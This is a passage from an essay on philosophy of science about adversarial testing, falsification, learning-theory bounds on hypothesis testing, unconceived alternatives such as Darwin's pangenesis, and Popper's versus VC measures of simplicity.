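Du Fay did refute one claim on purpose. The English experimenter Stephen Gray had written that the attraction of a body depends on its colour. Du Fay hung up nine silk ribbons of different colours and brought the tube near them. It attracted the black one first, then the white, and the red one last, so he was inclined to agree with Gray. But when he warmed the ribbons, the black and white ones no longer stood out, and when he wetted them, the tube attracted them all equally. He then used a prism to cast coloured light on white gauze, and the colours made no difference. He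 concluded that the dyes, not the colours, had caused the differences between the ribbons.

Using the prism was a severe test because it separated the effect of colour from that of the dye. So one person can alternate between exploration and adversarial testing, and exploration often supplies the claims to test. Modern scientists explore too. After Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller discovered high-temperature superconductivity in 1986, laboratories systematically varied the composition of their materials to see what affected superconductivity, since existing theory gave them little help. How much of science is exploratory probably depends on how many fields have similarly little theory to guide them.

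### Moulton and the adversary method

The philosopher Janice Moulton used Kuhn's account of science to criticise her own field. *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (1983, reprinted 2003) describes what she calls the Adversary Paradigm. A philosopher makes a general claim and opponents look for counterexamples, on the assumption that facing the strongest possible opposition is the best, if not the only, way to evaluate an idea. Moulton thought this approach came from an outdated picture of scientific reasoning. She had little objection to it as one method among many, but she objected to its being the standard for all philosophy.

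Part of her complaint is about aggressive behavior. She argues that people mistake aggression for competence, that they notice it more and find it more unpleasant in women, and that hostility is unlikely to bring out the best reasoning. But most of her objections would apply even if opponents were polite.

One of them is that opponents have to argue about one claim at a time, and to do so must accept many ideas they reject. But ideas usually belong to systems, and someone who loses an argument about one part of a system will tend to repair the argument or find another for the same conclusion. Moulton thinks it may be more effective to leave the details alone and show that a different system has more support. Lakatos thought much the same about scientific theories.

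Another of Moulton's objections is that the adversary method can't assess what she calls "programmatic" claims. Their supporters give a few examples that fit and promise that, with some modifications, a theory will cover the rest. They can then treat every counterexample as a detail to sort out later. Sense-data theories, which say that we directly perceive mental items, not physical objects, were popular for a time and then fell into disrepute. Moulton thinks nobody disproved them, and that people may have given up hope of working out the details. Scientists often protect young theories from counterexamples in the same way.

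The method also draws philosophers towards the most extreme opponents they can imagine. They write theories of knowledge to answer people who doubt everything, and moral theories to answer complete egoists, because an argument that convinces such opponents should convince anyone. Moulton objects that philosophers spend so long proving that something exists, such as free will, that they never explain what it is.

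Moulton's main example is a paper she admired, Judith Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. Thomson granted her opponents that a fetus is a person, and asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. She argued that they would have the right to disconnect themselves, so abortion isn't necessarily wrong even if a fetus is a person. Moulton thought this was as effective against an opponent as any argument could be. But it doesn't show whether abortion is wrong, and it leaves out most of what someone making the decision has to think about, such as how the pregnancy came about, what life the child would have, and what they owe to other people. The analogy couldn't include all of this without becoming another case of abortion.

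So reasoning that defeats an opponent can differ from reasoning that helps someone make up their own mind. Moulton thinks that Socrates had a third aim in his elenchus, or method of questioning, which was to loosen people's convictions so that they would start to inquire. She notes that Plato contrasts Socrates' friendly questions with the jeering of Euthydemus, who argues to win. Her view seems right about many of the dialogues, though Socrates presumably wanted to win too when he questioned Meletus in front of a jury.

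### Criticism as the community's job

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that science depends on four norms, which the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes reviews in *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* (2020). Scientists should own their results in common (communalism) and judge claims without regard to who made them (universalism). Scientific institutions should serve the common enterprise rather than personal gain (disinterestedness). Peers should examine claims critically before accepting them (organised scepticism).

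In ordinary conversation, we mostly believe what people tell us, so asking for evidence can be insulting. In science, everyone's work is supposed to get the same scrutiny, and Dutilh Novaes thinks this helps people avoid taking objections as personal attacks. Merton's norms have had many critics, and scientists clearly don't always live up to them, but Dutilh Novaes treats them as ideals that restrain self-interest.

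The philosopher Helen Longino asked what it takes for such criticism to work. In *Science as Social Knowledge*, published in 1990, she set four conditions:

1. There are recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. Critics and their targets share some standards that both can appeal to.
3. The community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Merely tolerating critics isn't enough.
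4. Qualified people have equal intellectual authority, so that a view doesn't prevail just because powerful people hold it.

Longino thought that a community is objective to the degree that it meets these conditions. Individuals can't be objective alone, because evidence supports a hypothesis only given background assumptions, and people rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares. One of her examples was the chipped stones that early humans left behind. Anthropologists who thought men's hunting had driven human evolution saw the stones as hunting tools. Others, who gave women's gathering a larger role, saw them as tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones were consistent with both views, and the first group had little reason to question its assumption until the second group offered a different one.

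Longino worries that scientists may never discuss an assumption they all share, so she wants critics who don't share it. This differs from Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame after a failed prediction. Her conditions don't settle who counts as qualified or how far a community should move in response to a bad objection. They also don't require scientists to try to refute their own hypotheses.

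### The iron rule

Strevens expects even less of individual scientists. In *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, another chapter of his book, he says that modern science depends on a rule with two parts. Scientists must try to settle all their arguments by empirical testing. To test two hypotheses against each other, they must carry out an experiment or measurement with a possible outcome that one hypothesis, with its auxiliary assumptions, can explain and the other can't.

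His illustration is an invented dispute from around 1830. Professor Capulet thinks that heat is a fluid, and Professor Montague thinks it is the motion of small particles. But the Sun's heat reaches us through empty space, where there are no particles to move. Montague suggests, correctly, that heat turns into rays and back again, but Capulet thinks this is a desperate suggestion. They agree to time how fast heat crosses a vacuum with a pane of glass in the way. The glass should slow or stop a fluid, but rays should go straight through, as light does.

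If the glass makes no difference, Capulet can reply that the fluid passes easily through glass, and the two agree to try a stack of panes. If the glass does slow the heat, Montague can reply that it blocks heat rays, and they agree to try other materials. Neither has to give in, so the argument continues and the rule makes them keep producing data. Strevens thinks this is the main reason science succeeds.

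He thinks this is why scientists don't need to be open-minded or self-critical. If they can beat a rival only with data, ambition and resentment will make them collect data. In the 1960s, Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally raced to find the structure of TRH, a hormone the brain uses to control other hormones. They had to process tons of brain tissue from sheep and pigs to obtain a milligram of it. Other groups gave up, and the two men shared a Nobel Prize in 1977. Rivals can also cooperate under the rule. Some physicists who searched for the Higgs boson hoped to confirm the standard theory of particles and others hoped to overturn it, but they agreed the experiment was worth doing.

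The rule as stated is incomplete. It doesn't oblige Capulet to publish a result she dislikes, so it needs something like Merton's communalism. It also doesn't tell anyone what to believe. Strevens accepts this and says that data are useless without some way to interpret them.

### Prover and Skeptic

Strevens doesn't mind if scientists are enemies, but Dutilh Novaes thinks criticism can work without enemies. She developed her account for mathematical proofs, which *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015) describes as "semi-adversarial" dialogues between two imaginary people. Prover wants to establish a conclusion, and Skeptic wants to prevent this, but not by every possible means. Skeptic can grant premises, offer a counterexample to a step that doesn't follow, or ask for an explanation of an unclear step.

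Suppose Prover wants to show that if *n* is odd, *n*² − 1 is divisible by 8. Skeptic grants that *n* is odd, so Prover writes it as 2*k* + 1, works out that *n*² − 1 = 4*k*(*k* + 1), and concludes that this is divisible by 8. Skeptic objects that some multiples of 4, such as 12, aren't divisible by 8. Prover then points out that *k* and *k* + 1 are consecutive, so one of them is even, and Skeptic has no further objection. The conclusion was already true, but the objection made Prover supply the missing reason.

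Dutilh Novaes calls two parties adversaries if each pursues interests that it can satisfy only at the other's expense. Prover and Skeptic make opposing moves, but the mathematicians in these roles needn't be adversaries, because both want a proof that works. She compares their joint action to dancing in pairs or pushing a car. She does not count organised scepticism as adversarial either, because scientists who check a colleague's work to advance knowledge also share a goal. Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, similarly describe the devil's advocate as a cooperative arguer who takes on an opponent's role.

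This answers Moulton's complaint about hostility. It also helps with programmatic claims, because Prover has to supply most of the argument. Under the method Moulton describes, a sketchy claim survives as long as nobody refutes it, whereas Skeptic can keep asking for the details. But Skeptic could say only that the claim is unproved, not whether it is promising.

Moulton's other objections still apply. Skeptic grants premises and checks one step at a time, so the game doesn't help anyone compare whole systems of ideas or weigh all the considerations that bear on a decision about abortion. Dutilh Novaes's game is a good account of deduction, and this is compatible with Moulton's main point, that philosophers treat deduction as if it were the whole of reasoning.

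### Opposed people and opposed roles

These authors reject different things when they deny that inquiry is adversarial, and most of them keep some form of opposition:

| | Rejects | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | trying to refute accepted theories, except in a crisis or when there is a rival | testing one's own guesses |
| Steinle | the idea that experiments always test hypotheses | tests, once a field has the concepts for them |
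| Moulton | hostility, and the strongest opponent as the standard for all reasoning | counterexamples, as one method among many |
| Merton | personal gain as the purpose of scientific institutions | colleagues whose role is to doubt |
| Longino | deference to powerful people | critics with different assumptions |
| Strevens | the need for a critical temperament | rivalry, if people pursue it through tests |
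| Dutilh Novaes | clashing interests as a necessary part of argument | opposed roles with a shared aim |

In a 1999 passage quoted in *Argumentative Ethics*, the philosopher Trudy Govier argues that argument is adversarial "at its very roots". If I hold a view, she reasons, I must think that people who deny it are mistaken, so they are my opponents on that point. This is true in a thin sense, but two friends who disagree about the date of a battle and look it up together would then count as opponents. Critics of adversarial science don't object to that kind of disagreement.

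Strevens and Dutilh Novaes have a more serious disagreement. Strevens thinks that much of the energy in science comes from people who want to beat each other. Dutilh Novaes admits that scientists compete for money, jobs and credit, and that these conflicts can't be eliminated, but she thinks they may corrupt science and that institutions should contain them. She also admits that she hasn't refuted the idea that a system of selfish scientists can work well. The race for TRH is some evidence for that idea, since it got two people to finish a job that others found unbearable. It is weaker evidence that rivals are good at finding each other's mistakes.

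## What failed hypotheses tell us

As people often say, failed hypotheses give scientists their most secure knowledge, because tests can rule out a proposed rule behind a phenomenon but can't prove one. The exception, as Duhem warned, is that a hypothesis may fail a test because an auxiliary assumption is wrong. But knowing that a rule is false may not help us at all to predict what will happen next.

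### Refuting almost everything and learning nothing

After three answers from the number box, 2<sup>97</sup> sets of numbers are still possible. For any number the player hasn't tried, such as 60, each remaining set that contains it can be paired with one that is identical except that it leaves the number out. So exactly half of the remaining sets predict a yes for 60, and half predict a no. The player has refuted seven-eighths of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible sets but has learned nothing about whether the box would say yes to 60.

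Trying 60 won't help the player predict 61. It removes half of the remaining sets, and exactly half of the rest still include 61. After 99 answers, the player will have refuted all but two of about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> sets, and only one of those two will include the last untried number.

Curve fitting has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* says that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points. Each new point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many others. The entry also cautions that testing a fundamental theory is rarely like fitting a curve, so this alone doesn't show that underdetermination is a problem for scientists.

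In practice, people learn something when a hypothesis fails because they start with a short list of hypotheses. If the player considers only four rules and the box's "no" for 12 rules out three of them, the remaining rule gives a prediction for every other number. Those predictions depend on both that answer and the decision to consider only those four rules.

### What a limited list buys

Suppose the player has a list of N rules and draws the numbers to try at random, with every number equally likely each time. Call a rule bad if it is wrong for more than a share ε of the numbers. Then:

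- A bad rule passes one test with a probability of at most 1 − ε.
- It passes m tests with a probability of at most (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.
- The probability that any bad rule on the list passes all m tests is at most N(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.

Because 1 − ε is never more than e<sup>−ε</sup>, where e is about 2.718, that last probability is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Lecture notes from the University of Oxford state the result for any fixed way of drawing the cases, not just for equal chances.

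With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 231 tests. After that many, the player can be 99% confident that every surviving rule is right for at least 95% of the numbers. If the box took only a hundred numbers, the player could try them all in fewer tests. But the formula doesn't depend on how many numbers there are, so 231 random tries would still be enough if the box took every whole number up to a billion.

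The player with 2<sup>97</sup> sets lacked this. If the list contains all 2<sup>100</sup> sets, the formula requires 1,479 tests, and by then the player would almost certainly have drawn every number at least once.

The result also fills a gap in Popper's account, which gave an engineer no reason to expect a well-tested formula to work tomorrow. Balduzzi (2011) makes the same complaint in *Falsification and future performance*, and answers that a bound on future errors gets tighter as a theory rules out more of the possible patterns of data. Like the formula above, this bound assumes random draws from a fixed source.

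### Choosing the tests

A player who can choose the numbers needs far fewer of them. As in Peirce's game of twenty questions, the best questions eliminate half the remaining rules, so ten such questions reduce 1,000 rules to one.

| Rules on the list | Random tests needed (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01) | Chosen tests needed, if each halves the list |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 231 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 369 | 20 |
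| 2<sup>100</sup> | 1,479 | 100 |

Random testing is slow mainly because all the surviving rules give the same answer for many of the numbers drawn. Scholkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, suggests that the freedom to choose tests is one reason Popper's idea of falsifiability doesn't quite match the measures learning theorists use. Someone trying to falsify a theory picks the tests, whereas most learning theory is about a learner who takes whatever examples arrive.

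The player can't always halve the number of possible rules with each question. If the player knows only that the box accepts a single number, there are 100 possible rules. Each "no" rules out just one of them, so in the worst case the player needs 99 questions.

The two methods also fail in different ways if the true rule isn't on the list. For example, if the box accepts the multiples of 4 up to 50, a player who considers only the usual four rules and tries 6 and 60 will again settle on "powers of two". A player who makes 120 random tests will almost certainly refute all four rules (the chance that any of them passes is less than one in a million). That player ends up with no rule but knows that the true one wasn't on the list.

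The random method doesn't need the true rule to be on the list. If the true rule is missing, any rule that survives is still probably a good approximation, though there may be no survivors. Choosing tests is much faster, but its conclusion depends on the true rule being on the list.

Random tests have a different weakness because their guarantee covers only cases drawn in the same way as the tests. For two centuries, people tested Newton's laws almost entirely on objects moving far more slowly than light. The guarantee doesn't extend to fast particles, however many of those tests the laws passed.

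Both methods also need correct answers. If the display is wrong one time in ten, ten chosen questions will bring at least one wrong answer about 65% of the time, and a single wrong answer can strike out the true rule. Over 231 random tests, the true rule would agree with every answer about once in 37 billion attempts. The remedy is to count each rule's disagreements instead of striking it out at the first one. The true rule will disagree with about 10% of the answers, and a rule that is wrong for 5% of the numbers will disagree with about 14%. Telling 10% from 14% takes many more tests. Angluin and Laird worked out how many are enough for a finite list of rules when each error is random and independent of the others. More tests don't help if the display is always wrong about the same numbers.

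### A teacher who knows the answer

So far the player has tried numbers one at a time. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied learners who can also propose a whole rule. A teacher who knows the true rule either accepts the proposal or returns a counterexample, a case the proposed rule gets wrong. The learner can't choose the counterexample, and Angluin counted a method as successful only if it worked whichever one the teacher returned.

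She gave the example of a learner trying to find out when one poker hand beats another. The learner proposes that the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher might show that this rule accepts too much with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which loses even though the rule counts it as a win. Or the teacher might show that it accepts too little with a hand that has no pair but wins because its highest card is a queen and the other hand's is a jack.

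An unhelpful teacher can make learning from counterexamples very slow. If the box accepts a single number and the learner wrongly proposes "only 7", the teacher can return 7 as the counterexample, which rules out only that one rule. Angluin proved that for rules of this kind, the teacher can make the learner try nearly every possible rule.

The learner can get round this if it may propose rules that aren't on the list. It proposes the set of all numbers that more than half of the surviving rules accept. Any counterexample then contradicts at least half of the survivors, so a list of 1,000 rules allows at most nine counterexamples. For the four rules of the number box, the majority rule is "2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 32 and 64". The player knows it is false, assuming that one of the four is true. If the true rule is "powers of two", the teacher might return 12 or 20, either of which would leave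 only the true rule, or 1, which would leave two rules. If the box is known to accept exactly one number, the majority rule accepts nothing, and the only possible counterexample is the number itself.

Popper wanted scientists to propose bold ideas that might be true and then try to refute them. Here the best hypothesis is one that nobody believes, chosen because scientists will learn something however it fails.

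*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to always allow such proposals. Suppose the learner is trying to find someone's ranking of three films. A majority vote over the surviving rankings could put A above B, B above C and C above A, which isn't a ranking.

They also show that the learner can do well without them if the teacher isn't malicious. When the learner proposes "only 7" and the box accepts only 40, the proposal is wrong about two numbers, 7 and 40. A teacher who picks between them at random reveals the answer half the time, so the learner needs only a few proposals on average, however long the list is. They extend this result to any "symmetric" teacher, meaning one who would return the same counterexample if the learner's rule and the true rule were swapped. One such teacher always picks the simplest case on which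 the two rules differ.

With symmetric teachers, the number of proposals grows in proportion to the Littlestone dimension. This is the length of the longest series of yes-or-no questions for which every possible series of answers fits some rule on the list. Each question may depend on the earlier answers. For rules that accept a single number, the dimension is 1, because one yes identifies the rule.

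Nature doesn't choose counterexamples to frustrate anyone, so this is better news for scientists than the worst case. But nature doesn't volunteer counterexamples either. Angluin's substitute for a teacher is to test each proposal on random cases and treat any failure as the counterexample. The i-th proposal has to pass

(ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2) / ε

tests. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 106 tests for the first proposal, 120 for the second, and about 14 more for each one after that. The bar rises because a learner who keeps proposing rules gives bad ones more chances to get through by luck. The risks for successive proposals are at most δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which add up to no more than δ.

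This guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the list. Scientists rarely have a complete list of hypotheses, but they can count how many they have tried. (Giving hypotheses unequal shares of the risk also leads to an argument for preferring short ones.)

### A limit on the life of the proton

Physicists use failed hypotheses to set exclusion limits. An exclusion limit rules out a range of values for some quantity, because an experiment would very probably have detected something if the true value were in that range.

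In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that united three of the four known forces. It implied that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most about 10<sup>31</sup> years. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years old, but physicists can test the prediction by watching enough protons that a few should decay early.

Super-Kamiokande, a detector in Japan, is a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water surrounded by light sensors. By 2020 its physicists had collected data equivalent to watching 450,000 tonnes of water, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>35</sup> protons, for a year. They looked for protons decaying into a positron and a neutral pion, and would have recognised a little under 40% of such decays, but they found none.

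If protons decay in this way with an average lifetime of τ years, the physicists should have expected about

1.5 × 10<sup>35</sup> × 0.38 / τ

decays. For a lifetime of 10<sup>31</sup> years, that is about 5,700. When the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing none is e<sup>−μ</sup>, which falls to 10% when μ is 2.3. The lifetime at which μ is 2.3 is about 2.5 × 10<sup>34</sup> years. After allowing for uncertainties, the physicists reported that the lifetime for this kind of decay is more than 2.4 × 10<sup>34</sup> years, with 90% confidence.

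The reasoning is the same as for the bad rule that has to pass m tests. Here, watching one proton for a year counts as one very weak test. The reasoning also relies on an auxiliary assumption, the 38% figure, which physicists estimate by simulating decays.

The limit covers only one way a proton could decay, and it doesn't show that protons last forever. It is still useful because someone with a new theory can calculate the proton lifetime it implies, compare that with the limit, and perhaps quickly reject the theory without running an experiment. Earlier detectors had already ruled out the simplest version of Georgi and Glashow's theory in the 1980s, and theorists moved on to versions that predict longer lifetimes.

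This works even if nobody has thought of the right theory yet. Whatever that theory turns out to be, it will have to be consistent with the limit.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Arguing that a theory is true because its rivals have failed is much riskier. John Stuart Mill warned that besides the hypotheses we have, there are "probably a thousand more which are equally possible" that our minds are unfitted to conceive. The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a historical case for this worry in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006). He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even when the evidence they already had supported those alternatives well. Today's theories may be better than older ones, but he sees no reason to think that today's scientists are better at imagining alternatives.

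This is more troubling than the 2<sup>97</sup> sets because Stanford's alternatives are theories that scientists later accepted. Most of the sets are arbitrary collections of numbers that no one would mind overlooking.

His main example is pangenesis, the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin published in 1868. Hodge (2010), in *The Darwin of pangenesis*, describes it as a theory of every kind of reproduction and growth. Darwin supposed that each part of the body throws off tiny particles, called gemmules, which collect in the sex cells and direct the growth of the offspring. This explained why children resemble their parents and how some animals regrow lost limbs. Because gemmules could lie dormant, it also explained how a grandparent's features can reappear after skipping a generation. Darwin was privately sure of the theory, and told a friend that if it was stillborn it would reappear,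 "begotten by some other father".

Darwin assumed that the parent's body produces whatever shapes the child's body. He did not consider that both bodies might grow from the same hereditary material, passed down through the generations. Biologists now believe roughly this, and it fitted the evidence of 1868 about as well as his assumption did.

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton reached this idea through a failed experiment. In December 1869 he wrote to ask Darwin where he could get rabbits of well-marked breeds (letter reproduced in Pearson 1924). If gemmules travelled in the blood, a transfusion from one breed should affect the offspring of another. Galton found no such effect. Darwin replied that he had never said that gemmules were in the blood, which is the kind of escape Duhem had in mind. Galton instead dropped the idea that particles travel from the body to the sex cells and kept much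 of the rest. He argued that the fertilised egg contains a stock of germs, the "stirp", and that only some of them develop. His evidence was that people can pass on features of their ancestors that they don't have themselves.

Galton's case partly supports Stanford's argument and partly weakens it. Darwin missed a serious alternative and, by Stanford's account, failed to grasp it even when Galton put it to him. But an adversarial test of Darwin's theory helped Galton find that alternative within a few years. A refutation can suggest which part of a theory to replace, as well as eliminate a hypothesis.

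Stanford's objection threatens the step from "the other theories failed" to "this one is true". It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a well-tested theory will keep working on the kinds of cases people have tested, because the guarantee for random tests holds even if the true theory isn't among those considered. Stanford could accept this, since he recommends treating fundamental theories as instruments rather than as true descriptions.

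### Replies to Stanford

Some philosophers think that the bare possibility of a rival explanation is no reason for doubt. Philip Kitcher's reply to a similar worry was "give us a rival explanation", and then we can consider whether it is serious. Stanford replies that his worry is more than a bare possibility, because the historical record is evidence that such rivals usually exist. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* denies that history provides this evidence for particular fields of science, but it leaves scientific realists, who hold that our best theories are approximately true, to show that there probably are no such rivals.

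Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber argue that modern scientific communities may search better than earlier ones, even if individual scientists don't, because there are far more scientists and they are better connected. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replies that the biggest changes in how science is organised have made it more conservative. Gentleman amateurs like Darwin could follow odd ideas at their own expense, but since the middle of the nineteenth century most scientists have depended on the good opinion of their colleagues. Since the Second World War they have also had to get their projects past peer reviewers. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious studies supporting conventional treatments higher than studies with equally strong evidence for unorthodox ones.

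He also mentions Kevin Zollman's models, in which a community that shares information more freely agrees sooner but is more likely to agree on the wrong answer.

All this is good evidence that unorthodox ideas meet resistance, but weaker evidence that nobody thinks of them. Someone had to conceive the idea in a rejected grant proposal, and another scientist may take it up later. Stanford is probably right, though, about the narrower point that a larger community isn't enough to show that scientists have considered all the possibilities.

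Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, give what seems to be the best reply, though they limit it to biology. They accept that Darwin overlooked the alternative, but point out that other biologists didn't believe pangenesis. The English writer George Henry Lewes agreed that it explained the facts better than earlier attempts. He objected that every part of it was a guess, whereas natural selection relied on variation and a struggle for existence that people could observe. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed four unknowns that the theory needed, starting with the existence of gemmules.

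According to Novick and Scholl, these critics were applying an old standard. Under this standard, biologists should first show that a proposed cause exists and can produce effects of the right kind, without appealing to how much it would explain. Only then may they infer that it is responsible in a particular case. If biologists mostly follow this rule, they are already cautious about the theories that Stanford's argument undermines. Novick and Scholl admit that this alone doesn't show that the theories biologists accept are safe.

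In 1944, in research that identified the hereditary material, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported that an extract from one strain of pneumonia bacteria could permanently change another strain. Enzymes that break down protein or RNA didn't stop the change, but enzymes that break down DNA did. The researchers worked by elimination, but their list of candidates came from chemistry instead of imagination, because the extract contained only a few kinds of substance and chemists could remove or destroy them one at a time. Some biochemists objected that a trace of protein might have remained and caused the change. Rollin Hotchkiss then purified the DNA much further, and it still changed the bacteria.

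## What a preference for simplicity adds

Avery and his colleagues could eliminate hypotheses by removing one kind of molecule at a time, but most scientists are left with several hypotheses that fit their results, and they usually prefer the simplest. People call this preference Ockham's razor, after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Sober (2026) notes in *Ockham's Razor* that Ockham wasn't the first to use it, and that many medieval philosophers took a similar principle from Aristotle.

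A preference for simplicity could be a guide to truth, if simple hypotheses are more likely to be right. It could also be advice about what to test first, or a way to allow for the number of hypotheses a scientist might have tried before finding one that fits. Most arguments for simplicity support only one of these interpretations, although people often cite them in support of another.

### Two kinds of simplicity

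*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, a 2025 review in the journal PNAS by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, distinguishes two meanings of simplicity. A model is simpler by constraints if it can fit fewer possible patterns of data. It is simpler by components if it has fewer meaningful parts, such as causes or variables.

Suppose a player of the number box compares "the box accepts the multiples of some number" with "the box accepts the multiples of some number, up to some limit". The second hypothesis is less simple in both ways, because the limit is an extra part and the player can adjust it to fit more sets of answers.

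The two kinds differ when the parts aren't adjustable. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, which has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions. A theory with few parts can also be very flexible. Suppose the box also takes decimals, and the player proposes that it accepts x whenever sin(bx) is positive, for some number b. This rule has only one adjustable part, but if the player tries 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, some value of b will fit any answers the box gives.

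Neither kind of simplicity is the same as being easy to understand. General relativity is much harder to learn than Newton's theory, but it explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet or an adjustable number. Astronomers who proposed an extra planet, Vulcan, could give it whatever mass and distance would account for the discrepancy between Newton's theory and the observed orbit.

Counting components can also make either of two rival hypotheses look simpler, depending on what is counted. In experiments that Sober describes, people took food away if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees learned to reach in ways the people couldn't notice. The chimpanzees may form beliefs about what people see, or they may only learn how people behave. The behaviour hypothesis requires only simple learning but a different explanation for each experiment, whereas the belief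 hypothesis explains many experiments with one complicated ability.

### Simpler hypotheses are easier to refute

Popper equated simplicity with how open a hypothesis is to refutation. He valued simple statements because "they tell us more" and because we can test them better. This made simplicity part of his adversarial account of science.

Popper tried to measure simplicity by counting the observations needed to refute a hypothesis. A circle passes through any three points that aren't in a straight line, so he reckoned that refuting the hypothesis that a planet moves in a circle takes at least four observed positions. An ellipse has five adjustable numbers, so refuting an elliptical orbit takes at least six. He gave circles a dimension of three and ellipses a dimension of five.

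Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) point out in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* that circles are no simpler than ellipses by Popper's own definition. He defined the dimension of a theory as the largest number d such that no set of d observations could refute it. Three positions in a straight line refute an ellipse, so its dimension is two. If measurements are too imprecise to show that three points are exactly in line, four positions can refute it, as long as one is well inside the triangle formed by the others. That makes the dimension three. The same positions refute a circle, so it has the same dimension as an ellipse in both cases.

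Statisticians measure something similar with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. Suppose we plot people's heights and weights and try to separate the women from the men with a straight line. If three points aren't in line, some straight line will separate them correctly whichever of the three are women. No set of four points has this property, so the VC dimension is three.

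Popper's dimension for the same family is two, because no straight line can separate the women from the man when three points lie in a row in the order woman, man, woman. His dimension is the largest number of cases the family can fit wherever they fall, whereas the VC dimension requires only that the family can fit them in some favourable set of positions.

The gap grows as we add measurements. With height, weight and waist size, we use a flat surface to separate men from women. Its VC dimension is four, but Popper's dimension is still two. Corfield and colleagues give the example of a woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist, a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, and a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. The man is exactly midway between the women, so no flat surface can put him on one side and both of them on the other.

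The better measure depends on whether a tester can choose cases or must take whatever turns up, a difference that Schölkopf pointed to. A tester who can choose needs only one set of cases that the family might fail to fit, so Popper's measure is the relevant one. A tester who can't choose needs to know how much the family could fit by luck, which the VC dimension helps to measure. Schölkopf and his co-author Yevgeny Seldin find a closer match to Popper's measure in the exclusion dimension, which comes from the theory of learners who choose which cases to ask about.

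Popper called sine curves simple, and critics often cite them against him because their VC dimension is infinite. But a player who can choose which numbers to test needs only four to have a chance of refuting every rule of the form "sin(bx) is positive". If the box shows yes for 1, 2 and 4 but no for 3, no value of b fits.

Both measures apply to families of rules. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, observe that Popper meant his notion for single hypotheses. In his example, "this law is a straight line" is easier to refute than "this law is a parabola", because he counted straight lines as a special case of parabolas. But each of these statements covers infinitely many curves. A single point off the curve is enough to refute an exact line or an exact parabola.

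Popper's defence of simplicity is useful in practice. If a simple hypothesis is false, we can often find out quickly, so we should test it early. But being easy to refute doesn't make a hypothesis more likely to be true.

It does tighten Balduzzi's bound on a theory's future errors, which adds three terms:

- its share of errors on the data so far
- 2.04 × √(share of capacity used)
- 0.83 × √((1 + log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ)) / number of observations)

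Here δ is the risk that the bound is wrong. The share of capacity used is the base-2 logarithm of the number of data patterns the theory could have fitted perfectly, divided by the number of observations.

Suppose a theory fits 10,000 random yes-or-no observations perfectly, and δ is 0.01. There were 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible patterns of observations. If the theory could have fitted only 2<sup>10</sup> of them, its future error rate is at most about 9%. If it could have fitted 2<sup>1,000</sup>, the bound is about 67%. If it could have fitted all of them, the bound is more than 100%, so the perfect fit guarantees nothing about future errors, which is roughly Popper's complaint about Adler.

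### Short rules are less likely to pass by luck

The bound for a fixed list of rules, from the section on failed hypotheses, gave each rule the same share of the risk. A player can also give shorter rules larger shares. Suppose the player writes rules as strings of 0s and 1s, in a code where no complete rule is the beginning of a longer one. A rule L bits long gets a share of δ/2<sup>L</sup>. The shares then add up to no more than δ, even if there are infinitely many rules. The rest of the argument is as before, and it shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule that passes all m random tests has an error rate of at most

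(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 231 tests and δ = 0.01, this gives:

| Length of the rule | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | at most 5% |
| 20 bits | at most 8% |
| 100 bits | at most 32% |
| 327 bits or more | no guarantee |

The guarantee holds whether or not the world is simple. If the true rule is very long, the short rules will probably fail their tests. The guarantee limits how often a bad short rule passes, but it doesn't make short rules more likely to be true.

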